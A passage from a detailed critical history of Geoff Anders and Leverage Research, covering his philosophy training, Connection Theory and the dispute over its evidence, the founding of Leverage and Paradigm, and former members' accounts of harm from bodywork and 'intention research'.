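# Geoff Anders: from academic philosophy to founding and leading Leverage Research

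## Philosophy training, a life plan and a theory of the mind

Geoff Anders is an American philosopher who founded Leverage Research, a small nonprofit research institute, in 2011 and still heads it. He studied at the University of Pennsylvania and earned a doctorate at Rutgers with a thesis on Descartes. As a graduate student he devised Connection Theory, a theory of human belief and action that became the starting point for his institute's work in psychology. He has since worked outside universities, alongside two movements that were young when he left academia.

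The rationality community is a network of people who study how to reason better. It formed around an online forum, LessWrong. Many of its members worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, as did the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, was already operating in 2011, but many of the people involved did not yet call their work EA, as Lydia Laurenson notes in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026). The two communities shared members with each other and with Silicon Valley's technologists and futurists.

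Laurenson, a journalist with friends among Leverage's former members, interviewed Anders on the record in 2024. Most of the following account of his youth comes from his recollections in that interview.

### From Descartes to Rutgers

By sixteen Anders was reading Descartes' *Meditations on First Philosophy*. He went on to Spinoza, who used axioms and proofs to set out his philosophy, including his argument for the existence of God. Anders, at the time a Christian, admired the attempt but thought Spinoza had not done it well enough. He spent free periods at high school in the middle of a public study area, surrounded by books and paper, working on better proofs. He then read Kant, who became his favourite philosopher. He eventually lost his faith, but he told Laurenson that he still wanted to do something very good for the world.

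His Rutgers thesis returned to the same subject. The entry *Geoffrey Taylor Anders* on the Swiss portal Philosophie.ch lists it as *Cartesian Concepts* and dates it to 2013, two years after he founded Leverage. The 208-page thesis addresses an old puzzle. Descartes held that people should accept only what is completely certain, yet he seems to have accepted a good deal of metaphysics that is far from certain. Anders argues in his abstract that Descartes came closer to meeting his own standard than many readers believe. To show this, he clarifies about twenty of Descartes' technical concepts, including substance, clarity, distinctness and "objective reality" (roughly, the reality that an idea has through what it represents). He then uses them to explain Descartes' first argument for the existence of God.

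Philosophie.ch lists no other publication under his name. It is unclear whether he ever held a university teaching post. Laurenson refers to him in passing as if he had been a philosophy professor, but gives no institution or dates.

Joe Corabi, a professor at Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia, was a graduate student with Anders at Rutgers. He thought Anders unusual in reading historical philosophers for their methods, which Anders believed could still improve philosophy, and credits him with overcoming Corabi's doubts about studying such philosophers at all. Corabi also complains that professional philosophers now swap deep questions for ones they can readily answer. His account is a character reference, since he is an old friend and occasional Leverage volunteer who wrote in Anders's defence, but it fits the thesis and what Anders did next.

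### The life plan

Anders says he planned his life in his teens. He would work out as much as he could in philosophy, then turn to psychology to understand individuals, and use that knowledge to understand groups and societies. If all of this went well, he would know how the world worked and could design good interventions. He would also know how to put teams together and equip them.

In 2024 he showed Laurenson a plain black-and-white diagram of this plan, with about ten boxes connected by lines. The first box reads "Answer all philosophical questions." Later boxes cover working out how society is built, finding a route to the best possible society, and gathering enough resources. The last box reads "Improve the world as much as possible."

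As a boy, Anders admired revolutionaries such as Lenin and Gandhi for how much they had changed, but he noticed that most revolutions were bloody and that some failed anyway. He concluded that he should study the world first and then change it gradually. He also had a model in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, in which a mathematician predicts the collapse of a galactic empire, followed by thirty thousand years of barbarism. He calculates that the empire can't be saved, so he founds a secret society of scientists to shorten the dark age to a thousand years. Anders's plan similarly began with developing a predictive science of human beings, which a small, well-prepared group would then act on.

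A career in academic philosophy would have taken Anders only as far as the first box of this plan. A psychology department didn't look like the right place for the next step either, because he believed that academic psychology was not a real science in the way physics is, though it could become one. He had read Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science who described mature sciences as working within a shared "paradigm" until a revolution replaces it. Anders thought that psychology had no coherent paradigm to replace, and that somebody would have to found the field.

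That explanation is coherent, perhaps more so than it was at the time. The plan's teenage origin rests on Anders's memory, and Laurenson does not say when he drew the diagram. His LessWrong comments from Leverage's first years, collected in Anders (2021), support part of the explanation. In them he refers an early questioner to a written plan with numbered steps and to a backup plan, and says that a superior understanding of the human mind was an important part of the whole. So the psychological step was there early on. His work at Leverage also overlapped with his doctorate, since he was running the organization for about two years before the date on the degree.

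Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning* (2015), a book about extreme altruists, briefly portrays Anders as a man determined to build a moral theory and a theory of the mind from scratch, ultimately to create an ideal world. Anders told Laurenson that the portrayal contains factual errors and feels like "a caricature." Laurenson does not record which facts he disputes. The ambition the book describes is close to the one in his own diagram.

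### Connection Theory and charting

Leverage Research (2023), in a draft history of the institute, dates both Connection Theory and the technique that goes with it to 2008. Anders was then a graduate student, working alone. The theory postulates that people have certain basic goals, which he called intrinsic goods, and that they act in order to achieve them. *A Critique of Leverage Research's Connection Theory* (2012), by a third-year psychology undergraduate at Denison University, restates it in plain words. It comes to four claims:

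1. Every person has a few intrinsic goods, things that he or she wants fundamentally, such as social acceptance or world peace.
2. People always believe that their intrinsic goods will eventually be fulfilled.
3. People revise their beliefs in a completely rational way, except where a revision would make them stop believing that.
4. People always do what, given their beliefs, will best achieve their intrinsic goods.

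Most of the theory's practical interest lies in the exception. If someone clings to a false belief or a bad habit, the theory implies that they think giving it up would leave them no way to get something they fundamentally want. On this view, argument alone will fail. The remedy is to give them another way to get it first, and the old belief or habit should then drop away by itself.

Anders's theory left out emotions and the brain. He wrote in 2012 that everyone at Leverage used something else for emotions. In the discussion under the *Critique*, the Leverage researcher then responsible for the theory admitted that it had no precise definition of "elegant updating", Anders's term for the rational revision in the third claim.

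Charting is the method for applying the theory to one person. A facilitator questions the subject at length (one commenter spoke of twelve hours) and draws the results as boxes joined by arrows, which run from the person's actions through intermediate goals to intrinsic goods. A full chart also records "modes", the different attitudes to life that events can trigger in the person. The facilitator uses the finished chart to predict how the person will change if he or she takes particular steps.

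Anders gave his own case as an example. For at least two years before January 2009, he had spent one to three hours a day reading random internet news sites when he should have been working. He then drew his first chart, of himself. From it he predicted that he would stop reading the sites if he found another way to get information about the world that did not disturb how he achieved his other intrinsic goods. For instance, it must not alter how he gained social acceptance or his relationships with his family. In January 2009 he put this into practice, and the procrastination stopped.

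### The dispute over the evidence

Most of the public argument about Connection Theory took place on LessWrong in 2012. Early that year Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, posted *Introducing Leverage Research* at Anders's request and asked the first questions himself. He said that his own model of the mind was built from the details of neuroscience and psychology, while Connection Theory cited almost no cognitive science and seemed to come from folk psychology, philosophy and personal anecdote. He also asked about method.

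Anders answered, without elaborating, that his method in philosophy was "essentially Cartesian". In science he judged theories by their elegance, which he likened to Occam's razor, and by their fit with the evidence. He said he used Connection Theory because it had let him predict a number of unlikely things, most of which had happened. But he also said of the theory, "I believe it is false; my concern is with how useful it is." Muehlhauser replied that this sounded very different from the opening of Leverage's web page on the theory.

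Anders had a reason to think the theory false. Muehlhauser quoted an earlier statement in which Anders said that the theory, in its stated form, was incompatible with physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. For example, brain damage can change what a person believes, and the theory doesn't allow beliefs to change that way. Anders thought that some variant of the theory might still be true.

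Another reader of *Introducing Leverage Research* asked whether anything could refute the theory. Nobody can observe an intrinsic good directly, so when a person acts against the prediction, a defender can say either that the theory is wrong or that the person had different intrinsic goods all along. Anders replied that a completed chart prevents the defender from choosing between these explanations. His example was a man who sometimes tried to improve when he played video games and sometimes didn't, and whose chart tied the playing to a wish to be cool. The theory predicts that once he believes he has a stable ability to be cool, he will no longer play without trying to improve. If he reports the belief and still plays without trying to improve, the theory is false. Anders conceded that almost any theory can survive bad results if its supporters keep adding to it. He said a warning sign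 was having to repeatedly change one's mind about what a person's intrinsic goods are.

The answer was fair in principle, but the test results bore out the reader's fear. According to the *Critique*, Anders drew charts of himself and a friend and derived sixty predictions from them. He tested twenty-two, of which sixteen came true, five were too difficult to confirm, and one was false. The student asked why sixteen successes out of sixty should impress anyone. That is too harsh, because it counts untested predictions as failures. The bigger problem is that Anders invented the theory, drew both charts, and was one of the two subjects. He also blamed the one false prediction on an error in the chart rather than on the theory.

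He had also examined the beliefs of seven people and reported that he could always explain them within the theory, either as rational or as needed to keep faith in an intrinsic good. It is hard to think of a belief that would fit neither explanation.

The student's other main objection was that psychologists have documented too many biases for completely rational updating to be credible. The Leverage researcher responded with one of the best-known biases, that people will give about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The researcher suggested that, under Connection Theory, donors give mainly for social acceptance, and the approval they earn hardly grows with the number of birds. The suggestion is clever and may be right, but it explains a result that was already known.

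Yudkowsky, LessWrong's best-known writer, had asked Anders about prediction in person at a meetup in Berkeley. In a comment on the *Critique*, Yudkowsky recalled asking what the theory would lead him to see that ordinary cognitive science would not, and Anders saying something to the effect that it was not there yet. He warned that his memory for such conversations was terrible. Anders remembered admitting only that he could not predict what people in general would do, or how often, though he could predict what a person with a given chart would do.

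When asked on the same page for a bold, refutable prediction that had succeeded, Anders gave the news-reading case. The prediction would have failed if he had kept reading, and he said psychologists would have expected no change. But he chose the case himself, he was both experimenter and subject, and nobody followed a comparable person who wanted to quit but drew no chart. People also give up habits without a chart, often in January. Anders granted that "you just used your willpower" was another possible explanation.

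The forecast was also less bold than Anders thought. PJ Eby, who helped people change their beliefs for a living, pointed out that books on hypnotism had long discussed what a person gains from a bad habit and how to provide it in other ways. Eby also argued that anyone who spends many hours mapping one person's goals and beliefs should predict that person better than someone with only a general picture of humanity. This seems to me the most damaging point in the thread, because it means that successful predictions are evidence that careful mapping works but almost no evidence for the four claims.

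Anders also credited the theory with enabling him to work more than thirteen hours a day for over two years, with only occasional days off. He expected Leverage to reproduce this result in others. A reader of *Introducing Leverage Research* replied that people often devise self-help methods that work for themselves but much less well for anyone else.

The Leverage researcher in charge agreed that the existing documents did not make a persuasive case, called their evidence preliminary, and said that the real research programme had not begun. Leverage planned to understand the theory well enough to design a proper test, then run some preliminary experiments. If those looked promising, it would train researchers until they reliably drew the same chart from the same data, and then begin large-scale testing. Similarly, the student had asked for more than a dozen charts of people who had no tie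 to Anders and no knowledge of the theory.

Charting won over some people who doubted the theory behind it. Corabi tried it and found the results "fairly impressive" in his own case, but was not convinced of the underlying claims. Other supporters were swayed by how valuable the theory would be if it were correct. The Bay Area effective altruist who wrote *Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence* had never met a conventionally educated person with knowledge of psychology who endorsed the theory, but had intelligent friends who gave it the benefit of the doubt because they could not put its chance of being correct below 1%. That reasoning supports testing the theory properly, but it isn't evidence that the theory would pass.

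### The floating pill

Anders later had a more general answer to the demand for controlled experiments, which Tyler Alterman recalls from a conversation around 2014. Alterman had worked in psychology laboratories at Yale and the University of Chicago, and left as researchers were discovering that they could not reproduce many published findings. He told Anders about this crisis of faith on a walk round Lake Merritt in Oakland. Anders asked him to imagine taking a pill, floating off the ground and touching down five minutes later, then taking another pill from the same jar with the same result. He asked whether Alterman would need a scientific instrument before he trusted what he had seen, and how many pills it would take to convince him that each one made him float for five minutes.

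Alterman had learned to treat the randomised controlled trial as the gold standard, and he kept thinking about the question. He told Laurenson that he and others at Leverage came to believe someone looking for very large effects could find many things scientists were not paying attention to.

The argument is sound within its limits. A control group shows what would have happened without the treatment, but everyone already knows that people do not float without the pill. The effect also starts and stops on schedule, recurs with the next pill, and would be obvious to a bystander.

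Anders's news habit had none of these advantages as evidence. Nobody knows how many people in his position would have stopped that winter anyway, it happened only once, and the only witness was Anders, who hoped it would happen. Most of what charting was supposed to do is open to the same doubts, since moods and habits change on their own and the person reporting a change usually wants it to be real. Eby's objection also applies here. A large effect can show that a technique does something without showing that its inventor's theory of it is right, just as a pill that worked every time would still leave its chemistry unexplained.

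### Into the rationality community

Anders had met his future critics before any of these exchanges. He wrote in an introduction on LessWrong, after the 2019 reorganisation, that he had visited the Singularity Institute in March 2011 and taught at the Rationality Boot Camp, a summer programme, that June and July. He described himself as the leader of a community "adjacent" to the rationalists, with its own techniques. The two communities were less distinct in 2011. Leverage was only months old that summer, and by early 2012, when Muehlhauser posted *Introducing Leverage Research*, several friends of the Singularity Institute had gone to work with Anders.

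## Founding Leverage Research and Paradigm, 2011 to 2019

Leverage Research began work in January 2011 and incorporated in 2012. The institute had no funding when Anders's first recruits joined. Anders and his early colleagues considered calling it the World Improvement Network, or WIN.

The first large donation followed a pitch to Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire and early funder of EA. Anders made the pitch in a New York hotel room during a Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology. He argued that the world's most stubborn problems persisted mainly because people understood human behaviour so poorly, rather than for lack of money, ambition or technology. He also showed Tallinn a spreadsheet of his working hours, which came to more than a hundred a week. According to Laurenson, Tallinn soon gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel later gave hundreds of thousands more.

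The thesis was appealing because one advance in psychology would help with most attempts to improve the world if those attempts fail because of how people think and cooperate. But it was too broad for anyone to work out from it what to study first, and working a hundred hours a week shows effort but not progress. The funders' reasons are unknown because every funder Laurenson approached declined to comment.

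Some early staff were as committed as Anders. Nevin Freeman had been giving half his salary to people working on AI. After he met Anders, he gave the money to Anders instead, and then joined Leverage as its fifth employee.

### How the institute worked

Leverage started in a New York brownstone and moved to a large house in Oakland, California. About a year later it outgrew the house and took a four-storey apartment building on Lake Merritt, which members called 454 after its street number. Perhaps half of them lived there, according to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous post by someone who befriended several members between 2016 and 2018. Anders said in 2018 that under a third of the staff lived on site and that new hires typically stayed a few months before moving out.

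Researchers chose their own projects. Freeman recalls telling recruits that they could work on ageing, factory farming or whatever else they liked, if they convinced the group they could handle the responsibility. Another employee compared this freedom to tenure. Anders wanted to see how people would organise themselves, so the group made rules and structures official only when they seemed necessary. By 2014 nobody could keep track of who was doing what. Anders then set aside a wall in the main conference room for colour-coded photographs of the staff, grouped by team, and people moved them as the teams changed.

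Larissa Hesketh-Rowe (2019), a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) who joined Leverage that year, describes the group's rule of thumb for when to stop in *Updates from Leverage Research*. Researchers followed a line of inquiry until it proved too hard or too dangerous, or until they had shown that what they were attempting was possible. They then decided whether it deserved more time. This let a small group explore many topics, but it gave them no reason to write up their work for outsiders.

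From April 2012, Leverage Research had a reason not to share its results. Its draft history describes the project as partly a "stealth attempt" at a cycle of human self-improvement. Researchers would learn how people work and use the knowledge to improve themselves, which would make them better at learning how people work. They did not know how powerful such a cycle might become, and they feared that others would misuse the results, so they adopted policies on what members could share. In 2015 Anders tested these policies on a class of trainees who were living in the same building as the staff. He told the established staff to keep certain information from the trainees and told the trainees to find it out, and the staff won.

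Secrecy, constant change and an unusual mission limited whom Leverage could recruit. It looked for people who would stay through large changes in their worldview and persist against opposition. Leverage concedes that the best candidates by these standards often lacked useful skills and experience, so they had to learn many jobs from scratch.

### Anders's formal and informal power

Anders was Leverage's Executive Director throughout. Hesketh-Rowe writes that team leaders' advice and broadly overlapping plans guided the research, rather than a traditional hierarchy directing it from the centre. Leverage Research describes Anders as good at finding compelling narratives, driving research, recruiting and raising money, but with little management skill or experience. The decentralised structure was partly intended to compensate for that weakness.

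Anders had more influence than his formal title gave him. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, many in the group thought he was one of the best theorists in the world. He was one of four people in the ecosystem who held the title of "master". A former member told Laurenson that the masters had a "halo" that blinded others to their faults, and the title made it hard to give them negative feedback. Many members lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and some foreigners' visas depended on their jobs. Even researchers who were free to choose their subjects could therefore depend on Anders and the people around him for a salary, a home and the right to stay in the country.

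### From ruling out AI to training people

The institute divides its first eight and a half years into four phases. The first, exploration, lasted until June 2014. Members considered no problem off limits and looked at meditation, ways of reaching consensus, drugs to raise intelligence, and sleep. Hesketh-Rowe also lists the fall of civilisations and the origins of Newtonian physics among the topics.

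Artificial intelligence was one of the first options they dropped, because they concluded that nobody could pursue it safely. Leverage Research lists artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) among the options it found too risky. It judged intelligence-raising drugs unlikely to work soon and sleep research too hard for the likely gain, so it rejected both. The decision on AI set Leverage apart from the Singularity Institute, whose main concern was AI. But Leverage kept the idea of a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up the next, and tried to start such a loop in people.

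By June 2014, training based on its psychology research looked like the best route. The group turned down a recent offer of a $10 million venture fund for testing its ideas about designing projects so that it could concentrate on training. The second phase, consolidation, consisted of about a year of checks. In the third, from May 2015, members applied the methods to themselves and one another. Leverage Research reports hundreds of models, techniques and practices from these years, and says many of them made people better at improving themselves further.

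Most of the evidence for this was the researchers' own impression that they were improving. One exception came in 2017, when a group of members became obsessed with Super Hexagon, a computer game that depends on fast reflexes, and found that charting raised their scores. Other people can check a score, but playing a game obsessively also raises it. The fourth phase was dissolution.

### Conferences, classes and friction

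While Leverage was still exploring, Anders also helped build related movements. From late 2012 he was a guest instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in short workshops, where he taught goal factoring. Students write down what they do or want to do and draw arrows from each item to whatever it helps them achieve. Going to work, for example, leads to money, and money leads to other things. The result resembles a simple Connection Theory chart without the theory's claims about belief.

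Who invented the method is disputed. In August 2018 an anonymous critic posted *Leverage Research: reviewing the basic facts* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and listed CFAR's class among Leverage's contributions. A CFAR employee replied that, according to longer-serving colleagues, CFAR's staff had developed the method independently. This is plausible because CFAR taught a class on goals at its first workshop in May 2012, six months before Anders taught there, although he had been teaching something similar in 2011.

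In 2013 Leverage hosted an EA conference in its Oakland house, which Anders and his 2018 critic call the EA Summit. Thiel and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, appear in the promotional video, and the philosopher Peter Singer joined the conference by video call. Leverage ran another in 2014 and then handed the series to CEA, which renamed it EA Global. Laurenson uses that later name for the 2013 event. Leverage also founded THINK, an early network of EA student groups.

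These services helped the movement and also gave Leverage a place to recruit. Leverage's leaders had decided that other organisations would not do enough to make EA grow, and they went ahead without them. Hesketh-Rowe later apologised for this on Leverage's behalf. The Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme that CEA ran with help from Leverage and Paradigm, caused particular trouble. Leverage hired four of the eighteen fellows and considered the programme very successful. But in a comment on the 2018 post, one applicant described an interview in which two interviewers spent about 25 minutes teaching "belief reporting", Leverage's method for checking whether a person really believes something. The applicant had to try it during the call and came away feeling "humiliated and manipulated". A second applicant described the same exercise. A former fellow wrote in 2021 that some fellows had not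 known Leverage was involved.

### Paradigm Academy

Paradigm grew out of the decision to concentrate on training. Leverage was a nonprofit, but much of its money came from Silicon Valley, where investors expect a return and believe that the best people make the best companies. In 2015 the Leverage team created Paradigm Academy as a for-profit company. Anders says they hoped to find a "training formula" for excellence. Trainees would sign long-term income-sharing agreements to pay the company part of their later earnings, a model some coding schools used at the time. It is unclear whether any trainee signed one. By 2018 Paradigm was charging for some workshops and advising startups, according to an EA organiser who had followed it from outside.

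Hesketh-Rowe gave Anders's title at Paradigm as founder and Executive Director, the same as at Leverage. He said in August 2018 that Leverage did research, while Paradigm trained people and incubated new projects. In practice the two were hard to tell apart. A commenter counted thirteen Paradigm employees on LinkedIn and found that at least eleven had worked for Leverage or an allied organisation. Critics suspected that Paradigm was a new name for an institute with a bad reputation, but Hesketh-Rowe denied in 2019 that Leverage planned to change its name to Paradigm. In 2018 Anders compared the two to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CFAR, which had also begun as one organisation. The comparison is reasonable for the legal structure, but because Paradigm and Leverage had the same leader and largely the same staff, anyone deciding whether to trust Paradigm had good reason to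 look at Leverage's record.

Some customers were satisfied with the training. Tara MacAulay, another former chief executive of CEA, attended a weekend course and found it surprisingly useful, perhaps more so than CFAR's workshop. She had not expected scientific rigour and still thought Leverage and Paradigm were a poor use of EA money. In 2019, Hesketh-Rowe estimated that the two organisations had given about 400 people some training and worked with about 60 in depth. The incubation work is harder to assess. James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics, moved to California in 2017 to join what Laurenson calls Leverage's startup incubator. It soon fell apart, and he worked on psychology instead.

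That same year, Anders promised Thiel at a fundraising meeting that within three years he and his colleagues at Paradigm would either find ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline, or create them with Leverage's psychological tools. Freeman recalls that the group hoped to work out why someone like Elon Musk can run several ambitious companies while most founders struggle with one. They thought personality explained the difference.

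The word "find" made the promise much weaker, because Leverage could keep it by recruiting ten people who were already outstanding. That would show skill at recruiting, but not whether its tools worked. Income-sharing has the same weakness, because a company can profit by choosing people who would have earned a lot anyway. Four people, including Anders, held the title of master, but there is no sign that the group ever produced ten. The collaboration broke up about a year before the deadline.

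Paradigm outlived it for a time. In autumn 2019 Paradigm had nine employees including Anders, about twice as many as Leverage, and ran Leverage's operations under contract. By 2020 it was presenting itself as a self-help organisation, according to a later comment on the 2018 post. By January 2023 Leverage Research was calling Paradigm a "former sister organization", though it is unclear when or how the two separated. In 2018 Anders had instead expected to eventually hand Leverage to someone else.

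### Reserve and the smaller ventures

The Institute for Philosophical Research was a nonprofit associated with Leverage. The 2018 critic cites its spending but does not mention Anders holding a post there, and it is unclear whether he did.

Freeman, Tyler Alterman and several others founded Reserve, a financial technology company, in 2018. They wanted to build a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steadier price than most, and to earn enough to support the rest of the ecosystem. Anders has no stated role in the company. Its money arrived too late to help Leverage 1.0. Freeman still runs the company, and in late June 2026 its token, Reserve Rights, had a market value of over $60 million. Two other employees co-founded the political magazine *Palladium* while at Leverage.

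### The argument over output

In August 2018, a week before Paradigm was due to host a revived EA Summit, the critic wanted people to reconsider attending. Leverage had spent $2.02 million from 2012 to 2016, and the Institute for Philosophical Research had spent another $310,000. They and related projects had used over 100 person-years of labour. The published results included some contributions to the two movements, the early conferences, and a website with seven blog posts. Connection Theory counted only partly as a result of this work, because Anders had devised it before he founded Leverage.

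Leverage's own later figures, 140 person-years and $3.8 million for the nonprofits, are larger because they run to June 2019. The person-years average out to about sixteen people at a time. The institute gives its peak size as 45, and in places writes as if only 45 people ever took part. An EA Forum commenter estimated that at least 60 people had worked there. Even $3.8 million is not much money for a research institute. The stronger complaint was about what able people had produced in years of work.

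Anders replied in the thread, first apologizing and saying it was his fault that people found Leverage hard to understand. He had tried to explain the work in 2011 and 2012, had mostly failed, and had decided to concentrate on research. He also used a calculation to argue that even if Leverage's research was worth nothing, its work in building the EA movement made it better than an average charity.

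Another commenter argued that Leverage might have taken more from EA than it gave. He guessed that it spent about 3% of its time on building the movement, so it would have been a net loss to EA if more than 3% of its staff would otherwise have worked for other EA organisations. This reasoning is hasty because it values every hour equally, and the hours spent starting EA Global may have been worth far more than most. Still, an average charity was a low standard to offer effective altruists, who believe that the best charities do much more good than the average one. Anders himself said that donors should consider Leverage only if they thought its research had some value, which nobody outside the organisation could judge.

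The critic also accused Leverage of hiding its past by keeping its website out of the Wayback Machine, the public archive of old web pages. Hesketh-Rowe said the following year that excluding the site had been a mistake, and that Leverage had done it because readers were digging up an old long-term plan and treating it as evidence of something sinister, when it was meant as a way to think about the scale of the world's problems. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* gives a more alarming version, in which the group's stated purpose was literally to take over the government of the United States or the world. Its writer was not a member and was reporting what people around Leverage commonly said.

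Hesketh-Rowe mainly attributed the lack of publications to the time writing takes, but a reader pointed out to her that this can't explain why Leverage removed work it had already published. Better explanations are the secrecy policy of 2012 and the institute's failure, which it later admitted, to write down much of its research. It had no official system for reporting research, and some researchers never passed on what they had found. To write up one old project, on mapping arguments, staff had to work from memories, interviews and more than forty documents. Hesketh-Rowe said she didn't know whether Leverage 1.0 had been a good use of resources.

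In his 2018 reply, Anders promised a fuller post within a month. He later edited the reply to say that his plans had changed and that people could email him.

### 30 June 2019

Anders traces the end to a conversation in mid-2019 with one of the leaders of the psychology research, who seemed to him "worn down" and "miserable". On 30 June he called everyone to the room with the wall of photographs, told them that the ecosystem "had ceased to fulfill its function", and began taking the photographs down. He told Laurenson that he cried throughout and forgot the others were there until he looked up and saw them all watching.

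Leverage Research gives three causes for the project's end, and says it might have continued if any one of them had been absent. The first was poor management by Anders and by inexperienced team leaders. The second was a breakdown in coordination as the teams grew and developed their own plans. The third was intention research, a study of apparent non-verbal effects between people, which began in 2018 and divided the group further. Anders acted when some researchers seemed to be suffering from it. The institute also admits that it disdained conventional wisdom, tolerated too much conflict, and habitually looked for psychological solutions to every problem.

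Anders's account is consistent with the institute's. He describes what finally moved him, and the institute explains how the situation had reached that point. Hesketh-Rowe's account of November 2019 differs from both. She specified only organisational reasons, saying that Leverage needed more central direction and that its teams had grown too independent to want it. She did not mention that anyone had been suffering.

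Anders still had the authority to close the collaboration at a single meeting, although Leverage had let its members choose their subjects, teams and methods for eight years. People got a month's notice, and some got a little money to tide them over. Emily Crotteau, who had joined in 2015, thought at first that he was announcing a transition. Some groups kept working in the building until the lease ended in early 2020.

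Four days after the meeting, a forum user called anonymoose posted *Did Geoff Anders ever write a post about the performance of Leverage* (2019), asking for the account Anders had promised eleven months earlier. Anders began a series of essays on Leverage's history that autumn. By the following summer, the series seemed to have stalled at the fourth chapter.

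## Former members' accounts of harm and Anders's responses

The suffering that led Anders to close the collaboration in June 2019 came mostly from methods that were only two or three years old. Earlier psychology work had consisted largely of talking and drawing charts, but even that had side effects. According to Laurenson, recruits in 2016 were warned that the techniques appeared to cause shaking, severe depression, paranoia, nightmares and sexual arousal. Some charting sessions ended in hours of shaking or in unexplained screaming. When James Dama moved into the building in 2017 and heard screams through the walls, colleagues told him this was normal.

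The warning counts in Leverage's favour, because recruits knew something about the risks before they agreed to them. But it also means the leaders knew about severe depression and paranoia before they started using stronger methods.

### Bodywork

Members learned of the new methods through a funder interested in energy healing, who in 2015 introduced some of them to Anna-Lisa Adelberg, the head of an energy healing school. Tyler Alterman expected "complete hippie nonsense", but found himself twitching on the floor while normally reserved colleagues wept around him. Onlookers told him that his body had responded even to gestures Adelberg made behind his back. Several members then took her two-year course, which cost about $10,000 per person. Leverage or a funder helped some of them pay.

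Around 2016, members examining their own minds began to report areas where they could not hold their attention. Some called the boundary "the partition", after the divisions of a hard drive, and they wanted a way past it. In 2017 the same funder sent them a practitioner of bodywork, or therapeutic touch, whom Laurenson calls David. He said he had learned from old masters in the East, and a former member remembers him claiming he could heal or cause cancer with a touch. After a demonstration, Leverage made him a visiting lecturer, and he became one of its four "masters".

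After David laid his hands lightly on him, Dama felt as if he had just woken from a month's sleep, and he no longer needed his usual two or three cups of coffee. Another employee felt extremely sick for days after a session. David explained very little, and Alterman, who was supposed to be his apprentice, says David spoke to him only in paradoxes and riddles. David soon left, and the members carried on without him. In one popular method, a colleague charted the subject while Emily Crotteau touched the subject's body and "read" it for hidden beliefs or images.

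Few of these people had any professional training in psychology. They were also one another's housemates, managers and, in many cases, lovers. Professional therapists avoid treating people they live with or employ, partly so that patients can leave if they want to. Someone at Leverage who wanted to stop might have had to refuse a boss they also lived with. Connection Theory also didn't help much with the feelings that resulted. Crotteau says emotion was "taboo as a technical concept".

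Anders himself had relationships with employees. In April 2018, one of these employees discovered that he had concealed another relationship. He described this to Laurenson as "the worst thing I've done". Many members believed that his romantic choices influenced who received the organisation's resources.

### The safety meeting of July 2018

By mid-2018, members described colleagues who could not work after a bodywork session as "taken out." An "emergency" meant that someone was, for example, screaming or convulsing and would need hours or days of help.

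On 4 July Crotteau called a meeting about safety. She had listed the ill effects she had seen in people who received bodywork, including bad headaches, fever, nausea, fear and an inability to be around others. Those giving it also had headaches and nausea, as well as exhaustion and what she called "metaphysical unease". Colleagues at the meeting added panic attacks, paralysis, ringing in the ears, rashes and persistent unpleasant mental images. Crotteau was horrified and recommended slowing the research down.

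Anders rebuked her soon afterwards. By her account, he suggested she had done something bad by making other people less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed that she and her close friends, including Dama, were trying to "monopolize" bodywork. Both accounts could be true. If he feared that her group was taking over bodywork, he might well have objected when its best practitioner warned everyone else about it. But his suspicion of her motives did not address the list, much of which had come from other people.

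Laurenson adds that bodywork impressed funders quickly and that Anders had promised Thiel ten masters the year before. She does not attribute this explanation to anyone, so it is probably her own inference. Anders also told her that his reasoning "did not work nearly as well" during this period, perhaps because of the psychological changes he was attempting. If he is right, the research impaired the person with the most power to slow it.

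Crotteau, who had once led recruitment, suggested that Leverage stop hiring, but it continued. On 16 August, newcomers and established staff met to discuss whether their research had run into "magic". Crotteau cried during the meeting.

### Intention research

Bodywork led some researchers to believe that they could pick up another person's thoughts without words. Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) describes the methods that followed. In "attention tracking", one person tries to follow the movements of another's attention by watching them, by placing a hand on their shoulder or back, or remotely. In an "intention read", the reader tries to say what the other person believes. The name comes from the researchers' view that what a reader learns depends on the reader's own intention.

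Leverage Research still says these methods work for some people. It says researchers could check a read by asking the subject to look inward for the belief, by comparing the read with the subject's chart, or by trying to change the belief and seeing whether behaviour changed as predicted. The first check is weak because people who have just heard a confident description of their hidden beliefs may well find them. When two readers disagreed, one would often identify a "lens element", a concept supposedly stuck in the other's attention, and their reads became more alike once they had removed it. But their reads would also have become more alike if one reader had simply persuaded the other.

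Nevin Freeman proposed a better test at the time. He asked colleagues who said they could read people at a distance to stand on one side of a wall and tell him whether anyone was on the other side. They brought him examples instead, and he could always think of another way they might have got the information. Freeman nevertheless believes his colleagues were investigating something real and would eventually have developed and tested good theories.

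Anders was impressed by an experience of his own during a bodywork experiment. While touching someone, he vividly pictured a warehouse with packages moving on conveyor belts. When he described it to Crotteau and another colleague, they exclaimed that they had found a warehouse too. This would be stronger evidence if they had written down their descriptions before hearing his, but Laurenson doesn't mention that they did.

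Members called the things they perceived in this way "intention objects". Some thought the objects had a will of their own, and some of those people called the objects demons. By late 2018 members of at least two groups had concluded that a person could catch certain objects from someone else. Former members call the months that followed the "Intention War". Tee Barnett, who had joined that year, says colleagues in his group accused him of passing objects to them "sort of like a germ" and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the group. Dama, who had experience modelling diseases, brought together representatives of the main factions to share reports of contagion and ways of containing it.

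The theory could hurt people even if it was false. Barnett's colleagues said they could sense an object on him whether or not he could, so he had no way to show that he didn't have one. Anyone who believed the theory also had reason to fear the people they lived and worked with.

### The information policy and the exit agreement

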